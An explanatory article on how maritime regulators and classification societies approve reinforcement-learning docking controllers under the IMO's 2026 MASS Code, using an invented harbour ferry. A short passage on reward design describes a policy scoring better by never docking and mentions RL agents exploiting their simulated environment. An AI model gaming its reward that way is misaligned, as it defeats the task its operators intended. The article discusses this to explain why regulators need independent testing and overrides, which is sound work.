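# What maritime regulators require before trusting learned controllers on autonomous vessels

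## How ships are approved, and why learned controllers are hard to approve

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat on which software does some of the crew's work, such as steering, keeping clear of traffic or docking. Engineers have traditionally written this software as explicit rules and equations. A learned controller is instead trained to turn sensor readings into commands. It is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers are adjusted by a training program. Before a vessel with such a controller may enter service, an authority must accept that it is safe enough. Shipping has long had procedures for accepting unusual designs. Since 1 July 2026 it has also had the International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), or MASS Code, which governments may choose to apply. The Code is technology-neutral,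 so a neural network goes through broadly the same approval process as any other ship automation.

### Who decides

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, writes the international rules, but each ship is approved by its flag state, the country whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a flag state to control its ships effectively in technical matters and to take the measures needed for safety at sea. Maritime documents call the flag state's government the Administration.

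Many Administrations lack the specialists and the worldwide staff to inspect every ship themselves, so the conventions let them delegate surveys to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society ("class" for short). Classification began in eighteenth-century London, where marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house wanted an independent opinion of the ships that owners asked them to cover. A modern society publishes technical rules, reviews a ship's plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard and the sea trials, and surveys the ship periodically afterwards. Classification is legally optional, but the Norwegian society DNV explains in *Certification of materials and components* that a ship can hardly trade without it, because insurers, banks, ports and charterers all expect it.

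*Classification societies* (2022), from the societies' association IACS, states that a class certificate attests only that the ship complies with the society's rules, and is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness. A surveyor might board the ship only once in twelve months, and then inspects only a sample of its structure and machinery. Class rules also generally leave out manoeuvrability and the number and qualifications of the crew, although a particular ship type or special notation can bring these in. Leaving them out is sensible for a conventional ship, because qualified people do the manoeuvring. A learned docking controller does not fit this arrangement, because it is equipment, which class would normally examine, doing a job that class has normally left to a person.

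### What each kind of approval is worth

Companies announce several quite different things as "approval", and the amount of evidence behind them varies a great deal.

An approval in principle is the earliest and weakest form of approval. A classification society gives it after a high-level, qualitative risk assessment, to affirm that a concept complies with the intent of the rules (Offshore Magazine, 2013). The British society Lloyd's Register warns developers in *Approval in Principle* that its certificate does not guarantee regulatory approval of the design. In June 2024, DNV gave the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime an approval in principle for a system that moves a key crew role from the ship to a control centre on shore, which supported the concept but fell far short of permission to operate.

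Design verification goes further, because the society's engineers check an actual design against the rules. They can do this case by case for one project. A manufacturer that wants to sell the same product many times applies for type approval instead. Under DNV's *Type approval scheme* (2021), this normally includes a design assessment, type testing and a survey. Type approval still concerns the design, while a product certificate confirms that the individual unit delivered to the ship meets the requirements.

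The scope of a type approval depends on exactly what the manufacturer submitted. DNV's *Type Approval Certificate* (2024) for a Kongsberg manoeuvring-control product meant that DNV would accept the product on every vessel it classes until April 2026. But the product was a hardware platform, so the certificate is no evidence of how a neural network later run on it would behave.

A class notation is a label that a classification society adds to a ship's class to show that the ship meets an additional set of rules. DNV has a family of notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships. For a notation, the society assesses an installation on a particular ship against the society's own rules. Only a statutory certificate carries the authority of the state. The Administration, or a recognised organisation acting on its behalf, issues the certificate to confirm that the ship complies with the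 international conventions. The evidence for statutory certification overlaps heavily with the evidence for class. Where a society acts for the Administration, its classification survey can also count as the statutory survey, and a ship that loses its class generally loses its construction and equipment certificates too.

### Equivalence

The main safety convention, SOLAS (the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974), specifies what shipowners must fit and carry. Under its principle of equivalence, an Administration may allow a substitute if it is satisfied, "by trial thereof or otherwise", that the substitute is at least as effective as what the convention requires. The clause appears near the beginning of SOLAS, and South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces it in a schedule.

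The clause contains no method, but the IMO supplied one in its *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013), known in the industry as MSC.1/Circ.1455. The company seeking approval, called the Submitter, can either show by comparison that its design is as safe as an existing one, or analyse the design's risks and compare the result with overall risk criteria.

Either way the process starts with a meeting about a preliminary design, at which the Submitter identifies the rules that the design challenges. The Administration then judges how novel the design is, using a small grid:

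| | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known application** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **New application** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Category 1 technology can go through conventional approval. Anything in a higher category counts as new technology and may need a risk analysis. A learned controller that docks a ferry would be category 3 if the Administration regards docking as a known application, and category 4 if it regards docking without a helmsman as a new one. The IMO's definition of new technology also includes proven technology in a new environment, so a controller with a good record in one harbour could count as new in another.

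For a novel design, the Administration and the Submitter agree on the scope of the analysis and the criteria for judging it. The Submitter must at least hold a hazard identification workshop, where designers, operators and safety engineers list what could go wrong and what already guards against it. If nobody finds a problem that rules out the design, the Administration can grant preliminary approval with conditions attached. For final approval, the Submitter estimates how often each hazard would occur and how bad it would be, compares the resulting risk with the criteria, and runs tests to confirm the assumptions. The Administration's experts should oversee the tests, and the test reports must include assessments of error and uncertainty. Final approval usually still comes with conditions on monitoring and inspection in service, which the Administration may relax as experience accumulates.

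Even when a society acts for the Administration, the IMO says that the Administration should keep some tasks for itself, including agreeing on the criteria and giving final approval. The IMO also says that a Submitter should not normally use operational procedures to make up for a weaker design. Having a crew member keep watch is therefore a poor answer to doubts about the controller, at least on its own.

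Before 2026, autonomous vessels followed this route to approval. According to DNV, each flag state decided for itself, some (such as Norway) with their own published guidance, and DNV acted as a third-party verifier for the Administration and the Submitter. The approval steps of the MASS Code still follow the circular's main principles.

Equivalence is awkward to apply to a learned controller, however. For a novel pump, the convention specifies what an ordinary pump must do, and an engineer can measure both. The IMO's older instruments were written for ships with a crew on board, and the MASS Code calls for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but nobody has quantified how safely a competent master docks a ferry in a crosswind. The Submitter and the Administration therefore have to agree on a basis for comparison before they can judge whether the controller is equivalent.

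### A ferry that docks itself

The MASS Code also supplies a vocabulary for describing what an autonomous vessel is supposed to do, and an invented example makes it easier to follow. Suppose that a small electric ferry crosses a harbour between two quays with one crew member aboard. An ordinary autopilot handles the crossing. For the last 400 metres a learned controller takes over and brings the ferry alongside. (The Code covers cargo ships only, so an Administration dealing with a real passenger ferry would be borrowing its terms.)

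The whole approval is based on a document called the Concept of Operations, or ConOps. For the ferry, it would describe the route, hours, passengers, thrusters and sensors, what the software and the crew member each do, and how control passes between them.

Each automated system has an Operational Design Domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which it is designed to work. These include the state of the equipment as well as the weather. The docking controller's ODD might be wind up to 10 metres per second, all thrusters working, a good position fix and no other boat near the berth. The Operational Envelope (OE) describes the capabilities and limits of the whole vessel, and it can be wider than one system's ODD. The ferry's OE might extend to winds of 14 metres per second, because the crew member can dock it by hand when the wind is too strong for the controller.

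If the wind rises to 12 metres per second, the docking controller is outside its ODD but the ferry is still inside its OE. The Code calls this a degraded state. The crew member takes the controls and the service continues. At 16 metres per second the ferry is outside its OE and must enter a fallback state, which the designers have to define and test in advance. The ferry's fallback might be to hold position in a sheltered part of the harbour until the wind drops. If it cannot hold position there, a contingency plan applies, such as calling a tug. If the ferry keeps trying to dock while outside its OE, it is in what the Code calls an unsafe state, which is the one to avoid.

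All of this depends on the autonomous system being able to detect whether it is within its ODD, as it should under the Code. An anemometer can measure wind speed, but no instrument can measure a condition such as whether a quay resembles the ones in training.

### How reinforcement learning produces a docking controller

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. At each moment the program receives the *state*, a list of numbers describing the situation, and outputs an *action*. It then gets a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. The function that turns states into actions is the *policy*. The training algorithm tries actions, adds up the rewards over each attempt, and adjusts the policy to raise the average total.

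For example, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) try to explain a docking policy in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*. The state has nine numbers: the distance to the berth along two axes, the error in heading, three speeds (forwards, sideways and turning), whether the vessel has touched anything, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The action has five: the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters, and the force of a third thruster that pushes sideways. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 400 units each. It trained in a simulator modelled on Trondheim harbour, and its behaviour settled after about six million interactions.

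The training algorithm had no prior knowledge of how the vessel moves. This makes the method attractive for docking, which leaves almost no room for error and happens at low speed, where wind and current matter more. Conventional controllers often depend on an accurate mathematical model of how the vessel moves in these conditions, which is difficult to write.

What a conventional controller offers in return is an argument that other people can check. Take the ferry's last few metres in the simplest possible form. Let *x* be the distance to the berth, *v* the rate at which *x* changes, and *m* the ferry's mass, and let the thrusters apply the force

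*F* = −*kx* − *dv*

where *k* and *d* are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. The first term pulls the ferry towards the berth and the second slows it down. Now consider the quantity *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², which is zero only when the ferry is at rest at the berth. If no other force acts, *E* changes at the rate −*dv*². That is never positive, so *E* can only fall, and the ferry settles at the berth from any starting distance. Settling is not quite enough, because a ferry that overshoots hits the quay. But if *d* is at least 2√(*km*), a ferry that starts from rest does not overshoot. A surveyor can verify both claims with a pencil, for every starting distance at once.

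The proof is about the model. Real thrusters have limits and delays, and real harbours have gusts, so engineers still have to test, but they know to check whether the assumptions hold.

### Why the usual evidence is weaker for a neural network

In design review, an engineer compares the design with a specification. A fully connected network of the size just described has about 166,000 adjustable numbers. The reviewer can print out every one, but none corresponds to a rule such as "slow down near the quay". The reward function and the description of the simulator are readable, but they specify what the developers asked for during training, not what the resulting policy does.

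A high score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, because training raises the score by whatever means are available. Suppose the ferry's developers award 100 points for docking, deduct 1,000 for hitting the quay, and deduct 0.1 for every second that passes. Early in training, when half of all attempts end in a collision, an attempt is worth −450 points on average, while floating offshore for ten minutes loses only 60 points. Until the collision rate falls below about 15%, the policy scores better by never docking. Anybody would notice that fault at once, but an omission from the reward is harder to see. For example, the Trondheim policy was trained without regard to harbour speed limits, so a high score was no evidence that it kept to them. Gjærum and colleagues also mention a well-known hide-and-seek simulation in which RL programs learned to exploit parts of their environment in ways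 its designers had not intended.

Failure analysis is also difficult to apply to a learned controller. In the standard methods, analysts break a system into components, identify how each can fail, and trace the effects upwards. This still works for the ferry's thrusters, sensors and computer, but not well inside the network, where no single unit has a separate function that can fail and a bad command can emerge even when every component is working. Under the 2013 guidelines, the Submitter is expected to have assessed all potential hazards and failure modes, including their frequencies, by the time of final approval. The Submitter can easily list "the policy misjudges an unfamiliar situation", but cannot look up how often it happens.

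Approval therefore has to rely more on testing than it does for a conventional controller. The docking state consists of eight continuous numbers and a yes-or-no contact signal. Dividing each number into just ten levels gives 200 million combinations, even before considering how one state leads to another. Engineers don't test a conventional controller on every combination either, but they can use its equations to work out what happens between the tested points. A network of this type divides its inputs into a very large number of regions with a different formula in each, so good behaviour at two nearby points is weaker evidence about the point between them. Mathematicians can prove limits on what a small network will output over a given range of inputs, but proving that the ferry docks safely would also require a model of the vessel and the water, which RL let the developers avoid writing.

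Statistics can replace some of the missing theory. If the ferry docks 1,000 times in independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. At forty dockings a day, that limit would allow a failure every eight or nine days. A million trials are practical in simulation, but if they run in the simulator used to train the policy, they will share that simulator's errors. The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the trials.

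The test evidence also holds only for the policy that was tested. Suppose the ferry docks badly in westerly winds and the developers train the policy further to correct this. The same 166,000 numbers produce its behaviour in every wind, so the correction can alter dockings that were previously fine. With the simple controller above, an engineer who changes *k* can recompute the condition for *d* in a minute. With the network, the earlier tests are evidence only about the old policy, and repeating all of them after each update is cautious but expensive. Under the MASS Code, a change that alters the ConOps means repeating the affected part of the risk assessment, and the Administration may decide how much work that takes.

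## The IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships

The Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body that writes the rules on ship safety, adopted the MASS Code in May 2026. Much of the code covers non-software matters such as fire protection, stability and the training of people who operate ships from shore. Developers of a learned controller mainly have to go through a five-step approval process and provide evidence that satisfies a set of principles on software and human control.

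The IMO uses the term MASS only for ships with technology that augments or replaces what the crew on board would otherwise do, so more automation does not in itself bring a ship under the Code. The provisions apply to individual functions, even where people on board handle everything else. A fully crewed cargo ship with one learned docking controller therefore falls under the Code if the Administration considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for that controller.

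The Code does not cover passenger vessels such as the example ferry, but suppose the ferry's Administration follows it anyway and the developers act as the Submitter. The ferry's size is less of an obstacle, because the Committee also invited governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume).

### Step one: deciding what the ferry must satisfy

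In the first step, preliminary design development, the developers submit the ConOps, an outline design, a high-level risk assessment that identifies the safety-critical functions, a register of outstanding actions, and an *approval basis*. The IMO does not define this last term, but it is in effect the list of requirements for this one vessel, because the developers must show by testing that they meet the requirements in it before the ship's initial survey. The Administration approves this document, and the IMO expects it to change considerably as the design matures.

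The ConOps underlies every step. The other documents fall due as follows:

| Document | 1. Preliminary design | 2. Preliminary approval | 3. Testing | 4. Final approval | 5. Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design documents | outline | yes | | | |
| Drawings and information | | yes | | yes | if changed |
| Risk assessment | outline | yes | | yes | if changed |
| Task allocation summary | | yes | | yes | if changed |
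| Approval basis and actions register | outline | yes | yes | yes | if changed |
| Regulatory gap analysis | | yes | | | |
| Verification and validation plan | | yes | | | |
| Test reports | | | yes | | |

The steps may overlap, and the Administration may accept a different process. Still, seven of the eight kinds of document are due at step two, before the main tests.

Drawing up the ferry's approval basis takes some interpretation, because the Code has no chapter on docking. Its third part has separate chapters for functions such as navigation and fire protection. Each chapter sets a goal and functional requirements, many of which come with more concrete "expected performances". Steering the last 400 metres seems to belong to navigation, which includes following a planned route and avoiding allisions (striking a fixed object, such as a quay). Tying up belongs to the chapter on anchoring,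 towing and mooring, which has no expected performances. An autonomous mooring arrangement "should allow the safe conduct of these operations", and the developers and the Administration have to work out what distances and speeds meet that requirement. They can also agree to waive chapters that do not apply, such as the one on remote operation.

### The software principles

Chapter 10 of the Code contains eight principles for software: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the prevention of unintended bias. Some of these are more common in AI guidelines than in ship rules, but all eight apply to any software that supports autonomous or remote functions. Developers may use existing software quality standards to show that they have followed the principles. The IMO lists several, including IEC 61508,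 a general standard for safety-related electronics, and the IACS requirements for computer-based systems.

Under proportionality, software needs an explicit and well-defined ODD. The ferry's developers could name the two quays it serves instead of defining which quays resemble those in training. That would make the ODD explicit, but it would not help if the port authority fitted new fenders to one of the quays or moored a barge alongside.

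Robustness means that software performs consistently with its intended objectives in varied circumstances. The reward only approximates the objectives in the ConOps, so the developers would do better to report how often the ferry touched the quay too hard, broke the harbour speed limit or aborted an attempt than its average reward. The reliability principle also requires them to keep testing the software throughout its life.

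For accountability, people should be able to audit the software and trace it to the organisations that developed, deployed or operate it. The ferry's developers would need to keep the training program, the reward function, the simulator version and a record of who released which network. The provision on unintended bias is a single sentence that does not define the term. It might cover a policy that docks badly in westerly winds because the simulator rarely produced them, but this is a guess.

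### Whether each decision needs an explanation

The principle of transparency and explainability could be the hardest for a neural network to satisfy, depending on how the Administration reads it. Under the first of its two sentences, software "should be transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", and this extends to "all decision-making processes". Read alone, that seems to require a reason for every thruster command, which a network with 166,000 adjustable numbers does not provide.

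According to the second sentence, transparency and explainability should ensure that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. On this reading, the explanation covers the system and how its developers built it. The developers could comply by training the crew on what the controller does and its limits, and by keeping a development record that an auditor can follow.

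The second reading has more support in the text. The IMO refers to decision-making *processes* and nowhere asks for a reason for each decision. The related provisions also concern what the system is doing more than why. Operators should be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", verify decisions "as appropriate", and see timely indicators of task status. A display with the ferry's planned track, its current speed and a warning that the wind is near the limit would do much to meet these provisions without explaining how the network works internally.

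However, if staff training and good records were enough, the words "for all decision-making processes" would add little. An operator who has to verify a decision may also need to know what prompted it. For example, if the ferry stops 30 metres from the quay, the crew member wants to know whether it has detected a swimmer or lost its position fix. A strict Administration could therefore ask for explanations of at least the unusual decisions, and nothing in the Code would prevent it. The developers should settle this question when they agree on the approval basis, because discovering at step four that the Administration holds the other reading is expensive.

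### Oversight, override and records

The IMO requires a human master to be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. The master may be at a control centre on shore, but must be on board if anyone else is. The ferry's one crew member would therefore have to be its master.

Crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operations should always be able and prepared to take over from the software, "without risk to the outcome of the task". They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. The IMO does not say how many seconds are ample. For docking, the answer depends on distance and speed, and the developers can calculate it. Suppose that the crew member needs *T* seconds to notice a problem and take control, and that the ferry, moving at speed *v*, can then slow down at a rate *a*. It covers *vT* metres before the takeover and *v*²/2*a* metres while stopping, so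 it needs to be at least

*D* = *vT* + *v*²/2*a*

from the quay. If *T* is 15 seconds and *a* is 0.05 metres per second squared, a ferry moving at 1 metre per second needs 25 metres. At 0.3 metres per second it needs 5.4 metres. A controller that is still doing 1 metre per second when it is 15 metres out leaves the crew member only five seconds, however well it usually docks.

The formula gives the Administration a speed limit for each distance, down to speeds at which touching the quay does no harm. An inspector can use a log to check that the vessel kept to the limit, without examining the network. But the formula assumes that the controller holds its speed until the crew member takes over. A faulty controller might accelerate, so a cautious Administration would calculate the distances for full thrust towards the quay.

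The requirement for an override is more concrete. The means of overriding an autonomous navigation system should be "simple to operate, independent of the systems that they control", and let a person take control immediately. If the system fails, there should be another way to operate the ship safely. On the ferry, a stop button on the docking computer's touchscreen would not be independent, because the computer has to process the request. A lever that physically disconnects the computer from the thrusters and connects the crew member's controls would be independent. Engineers can verify such a lever with ordinary methods, and their evidence holds however the network behaves, but the lever is only useful if somebody realises in time that it is needed.

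The IMO therefore also requires alerts, including one when a critical system has left or is about to leave its ODD. The ferry can give this alert only for conditions it can measure.

The navigation system should provide a means of complying with COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Decisions to alter course or speed should be timely, within safe operating limits and based on an assessment of the risk. Avoiding one hazard should not create another that is intolerable. An autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, so other vessels don't have to give it extra room. The developers have limited the ODD of the ferry's docking controller to times when no other boat is near the berth, so most of these requirements don't affect it. If a kayak appears between the ferry and the quay, the controller is outside its ODD and the crew member should take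 over. The developers still have to show that the ferry detects the kayak and that its first reaction does not push it into the quay.

Finally, the ship should keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions, and hand them over to the Administration or accident investigators on request. A learned controller can meet this requirement with little storage. A policy like the one trained for Trondheim harbour takes in nine numbers and puts out five. Storing all fourteen numbers ten times a second, at four bytes each, takes about 1.5 gigabytes over 30 days (camera and radar data would need far more). If the developers also keep the exact version of the network, and it uses no random numbers, investigators can feed it the same inputs and get the same commands. They can also change one input at a time to find out which one mattered, which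 isn't possible with a human helmsman.

### Step two: analysing the risks and planning the tests

At the second step, preliminary design approval, the developers submit a full risk assessment and a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The Administration should be able to judge the crew's workload from this summary. A regulatory gap analysis lists every rule the ship deviates from and explains why the alternative is equivalent.

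The risk assessment must cover random, systematic and systemic hazards. The IMO defines a systematic failure as one that results from inadequate work processes. A systemic failure can come from the malfunction of a distinct component or from inherent flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions between its parts. Systemic failures therefore include a neural network issuing a bad command while every component is working, so an assessment that lists only sensor and thruster failures would be incomplete.

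The IMO leaves the choice of method open, but a footnote refers to several, two of which are particularly relevant here. One is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. Instead of asking which component might break, analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They then consider how each command could be unsafe. For the ferry's command "reverse thrust", they would ask what happens if the controller:

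- does not give it when the ferry approaches the quay
- gives it when a boat is close behind
- gives it too late
- stops it too soon

For each unsafe case, the analysts look for causes. For example, the controller might reverse too late because its position fix is two seconds old. From these causes they derive constraints, such as the distance by which the ferry must have slowed to a given speed, and scenarios for the test plan. They can do all of this without examining the inside of the network.

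The other method is the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Analysts describe how the ship uses automation, identify what could go wrong with each control action, and then examine the mitigations, which are the measures that would keep a failure from causing an accident. They weigh the severity of the worst outcome against the number and effectiveness of those mitigations. They do not need to estimate how often the software fails, which helps when that rate is unknown. The IMO describes risk assessment as a similar sequence of hazard and mitigation analysis, risk evaluation and risk control.

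Both methods help list what a neural network could do wrong, but neither supplies the failure frequencies that the 2013 guidelines call for. The IMO puts more weight on independent layers of mitigation, in numbers proportional to the risk. The ferry's layers might be a program that blocks any command that would break the speed limit for a given distance, a crew member with the override lever, and a fallback of holding position in sheltered water. These layers are independent only if no single event can defeat them all. If the controller and the blocking program use the same position fix, an error in that fix can defeat both.

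The last document of step two is the verification and validation plan, or V and V plan. Verification checks that the ship and its systems meet their technical requirements at a given stage of development, and validation that they are effective, dependable and safe in real operation. The IMO lists eight things for the plan to consider. The tests in the right-hand column are invented for the ferry:

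| The plan should consider | On the ferry |
|---|---|
| High-risk functions and components from the risk assessment | Slowing down in the last 50 metres |
| Boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints | Docking in wind of exactly 10 metres per second, and just above it |
| Cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components | An attempt to load an unauthorised network onto the docking computer |
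| Incorrect and unexpected inputs, sequences and timing | A position that jumps by five metres, or a wind reading that arrives late |
| How the system reacts to faults and failures | Loss of one thruster 40 metres from the quay |
| Fail-safe modes and fallback states | Holding position in the sheltered area in a strong wind |
| Operational procedures for the tests | Who may stop a trial, and on what signal |
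| Hazards that the tests themselves could introduce | Trials without passengers and with soft fenders on the quay |

Unexpected inputs matter most for a learned controller. Engineers who write explicit rules can usually predict how those rules will handle an impossible sensor reading, but a neural network outputs a command for any input, and developers often have to run it to find out what that command will be.

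The developers have to submit the plan for approval at step two, while the test reports of step three only go to the Administration "for information". By the end of step two, the design should be clear enough for the parties to set performance criteria that tests can check. If the Administration agrees to vague criteria, it will have little to hold the developers to later. Fixing the criteria early also prevents the developers from choosing, after seeing the results, the measure on which their policy did best.

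### Step three: testing in simulation and on the water

The third step is testing. The IMO calls for a structured sequence of detailed simulation, component tests, integration tests and system tests, and recommends model tests or simulation before tests of the whole ship. Developers submit each test procedure in advance and a report afterwards that links the results to the design documents and the plan.

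Simulation may form part of the testing, but it "should not replace full-scale testing". This probably means that no ship should receive final approval on simulation alone. It is unlikely to mean that developers must repeat every simulated test on the water, since some simulated scenarios are too dangerous to stage. The IMO sets no minimum number of real trials and no rule for how much a simulated docking counts compared with a real one.

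Developers need both simulated and real trials. A ferry that docks forty times a day can complete 1,000 dockings in 25 days, but even if none fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 dockings without a failure, or more than twenty years. Only simulation can supply that many, and developers have to establish that the simulator is accurate by running the same manoeuvres both in simulation and on the water, then comparing the tracks.

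A ship has to operate in full-scale trials before it has its certificate, so the IMO created a provisional certificate. The Administration (the flag state) may issue one before the full-scale test if the developers have tested and verified the individual systems and the Administration has accepted any simulation results after review and approved the updated design documents. The certificate is limited to a stated period and area. During the committee's discussions, some delegations were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue it, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The adopted text assigns this to the flag state.

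Ships on trial should also have extra layers of mitigation, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. The ferry might spend its first two months docking without passengers, with a second crew member at the override lever. These precautions are sensible, but they make the results harder to interpret. If the crew member takes over in 30 of 1,000 dockings, nobody knows how many of the 30 would have ended badly. Counting all 30 as failures could overstate the controller's failure rate, but the trials would show almost nothing if none were counted. The trial plan should therefore set out in advance how takeovers will be classified.

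### Steps four and five: the certificate and the first retraining

For final approval, the developers submit the final design documents, a summary of why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one, and a statement that they have shown compliance with the approval basis. They also propose how surveyors should inspect the new systems in service. This gives the developers of a learned controller considerable influence over its inspection, since few surveyors have experience of inspecting neural networks. The ferry's developers might propose that the surveyor replay a fixed set of 500 recorded approaches through the installed network every year and compare its commands with the originals. The surveyor could then tell whether the network had been altered, but not whether the harbour had changed since the recordings were made.

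After an initial survey, the Administration or a recognised organisation issues the MASS Safety Certificate. An attached record sets out the ConOps, operating limits, fallback states, division of tasks and authorised deviations from other rules. The signing official certifies that the ship's autonomous functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". This is a stronger assurance than a class certificate, which IACS stresses is not a warranty of safety, although a classification society could issue both.

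Step five is operation, with annual, intermediate and renewal surveys. The IMO also calls for additional surveys after major repairs or modifications to autonomous systems, which may include updates that "may affect the compatibility, security and stability of any software system". Suppose the ferry's developers retrain the network after a winter of poor dockings in westerly winds. The new network has the same types of input and output and the same size as the old one. It runs on the same computer, is no easier to hack, and never crashes. On a narrow reading, the update does not affect compatibility, security or stability, so it needs no additional survey, even though every command the controller gives may have changed.

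The rule on repeating the risk assessment does not clearly close this gap, because it applies when a change in systems or assumptions results in a change to the ConOps. The ConOps describes the ferry's route, limits and crew, and that description can stay the same after retraining. Other provisions give an Administration grounds to survey every retrained network. The list of modifications is only illustrative, the operator should re-evaluate the ConOps after any software change, and software needs testing and assurance throughout its life. It would be safer to require these surveys in the approval basis from the start, for example by defining any change to the network's parameters as a major modification.

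### No numerical target and no test for machine learning

The Code contains no figure for how safe an autonomous ship has to be, only the comparison with a conventional ship. The IMO's definitions do not help much. They describe an intolerable risk as one that would "neither be negligible nor tolerable". The framework for the ConOps gives "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" as an example of a traffic limit, and developers must propose the value of X.

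There is a reasonable case for leaving the figures out. The Code covers everything from automatic mooring to ocean navigation, and a single accident rate would suit few of these functions. Any figure would also have been largely guesswork, since there are few autonomous ships to learn from. Without figures, however, two Administrations can set very different standards for the same controller. The IMO seems to allow for this, because a ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new Administration must fully satisfy itself before issuing another.

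The Code does not use the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the IMO's announcement of the adoption, calls the ships "AI-enabled", but the rules have no equivalent term. A technology-neutral code does not need to name a technique, and several provisions, such as those on unexpected inputs and auditable data sources, apply readily to trained networks. But the Code gives developers no method specific to these networks. It has no test for whether training conditions resemble the real harbour, no criterion for a simulator used in training, no measure of how a policy behaves between tested points, and no procedure for approving a retrained network. The European Union has proposed that the IMO develop performance standards for AI, and classification societies such as DNV have more detailed rules. For now, each Administration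 has to fill the gaps by agreement with the Submitter.

### The route to a mandatory code

The voluntary Code is meant to lead to a mandatory one after an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies apply the Code and report how it works. The trade body Shipping Australia likens this phase to a stress test and says the Code is still untested in the real world. The Committee agreed in May 2026 to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework, according to the IMO. South Korea had proposed three stages, modelled on the similar phase for the ballast water convention, and Japan, which has four trial ships in a national project, had proposed a standard feedback form.

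Under the current road map, drafting of the mandatory code begins in 2028. The Committee is to adopt it, together with a new SOLAS chapter, by 1 July 2030, and it is to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and accepted that it might have to revisit the 2030 adoption target. Delegations also noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships. This matters particularly for learned controllers, because much of the Code depends on an Administration that can judge a test plan and negotiate criteria. An Administration that cannot do this itself will have to rely heavily on a classification society.

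The framework for the experience-building phase is on the agenda of the Committee's next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, there is therefore no outcome. The working group's draft instructions include designing a reporting template and choosing its data fields. If the template has no field for whether a function uses a learned controller, the drafters of the mandatory code will not be able to tell from the reports whether learned controllers fail more often than conventional ones, or in different ways.

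## DNV's rules for autonomous ships and its AI assurance method

DNV published its first guideline for autonomous ships in 2018, eight years before the IMO adopted the MASS Code. It revised the guideline, DNV-CG-0264, in 2021 and 2024, and has offered class notations based on it since January 2025. In 2023 DNV issued a recommended practice, DNV-RP-0671, on assuring systems that contain AI. The developers of the example ferry would probably want both documents. The guideline covers watchkeeping, machinery, control centres and radio links, but DNV's public descriptions of it do not mention neural networks. The recommended practice does cover neural networks, but is general enough to apply to a web shop's recommendations as well as to a ship.

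DNV distributes the full texts through an online account, so most public statements about what they require come from DNV's own summaries and papers by its staff.

### The AROS notations

The notations share the name AROS, for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships. DNV has one for each of four functions: navigation, engineering (the machinery), safety, and operations, which means the ship's particular mission. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, explain that each notation also carries two qualifiers. One gives the location of control, which can be on board, off the ship or a mix of both. The other gives the mode of operation. The table below follows the four categories in DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, with the ferry added as an illustration:

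| Mode | Who decides | Docking the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person away from the vessel | An operator on shore steers by camera |
| Decision support | A person, with advice from software | A display suggests an approach speed and the crew member steers |
| Supervised autonomy | Software, while a person watches and can stop it | The network docks and the crew member keeps a hand near the lever |
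| Full autonomy | Software, with human intervention only in exceptional circumstances | The network docks and nobody watches |

The ferry would need a navigation notation for supervised autonomy, with control on board. According to DNV, the operator in this mode learns the system's intended actions in real time. A conventional controller that follows a planned track can display the track. A policy like the one for Trondheim harbour outputs only thruster commands for the next instant, so it has no plan to display. The developers could forecast the ferry's track by running the network forward against a model of the ferry. At ten commands a second, a 30-second forecast takes 300 runs of the network, or about 50 million multiplications, which a modern computer can handle easily. But the forecast depends on the accuracy of the ferry model. If the model underestimates the wind, the display will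 show a gentle docking while the ferry drifts towards the quay.

Using the network for decision support first, to build up a record before letting it steer, does not work well here because no crew member can approve five thruster commands ten times a second. The network would have to advise on something slower, such as the approach speed, and a record of good advice about speed is weak evidence of how well it handles the thrusters.

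DNV's engineers say the notations combine a risk-based process, which comes from the guideline, with a set of functional requirements. Their examples of these requirements are broad. A vessel should be able to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the vessel. One of the engineers, Are Jørgensen, explains that no list of requirements can fully cover designs this new, so the notations have to rely heavily on the risk-based process.

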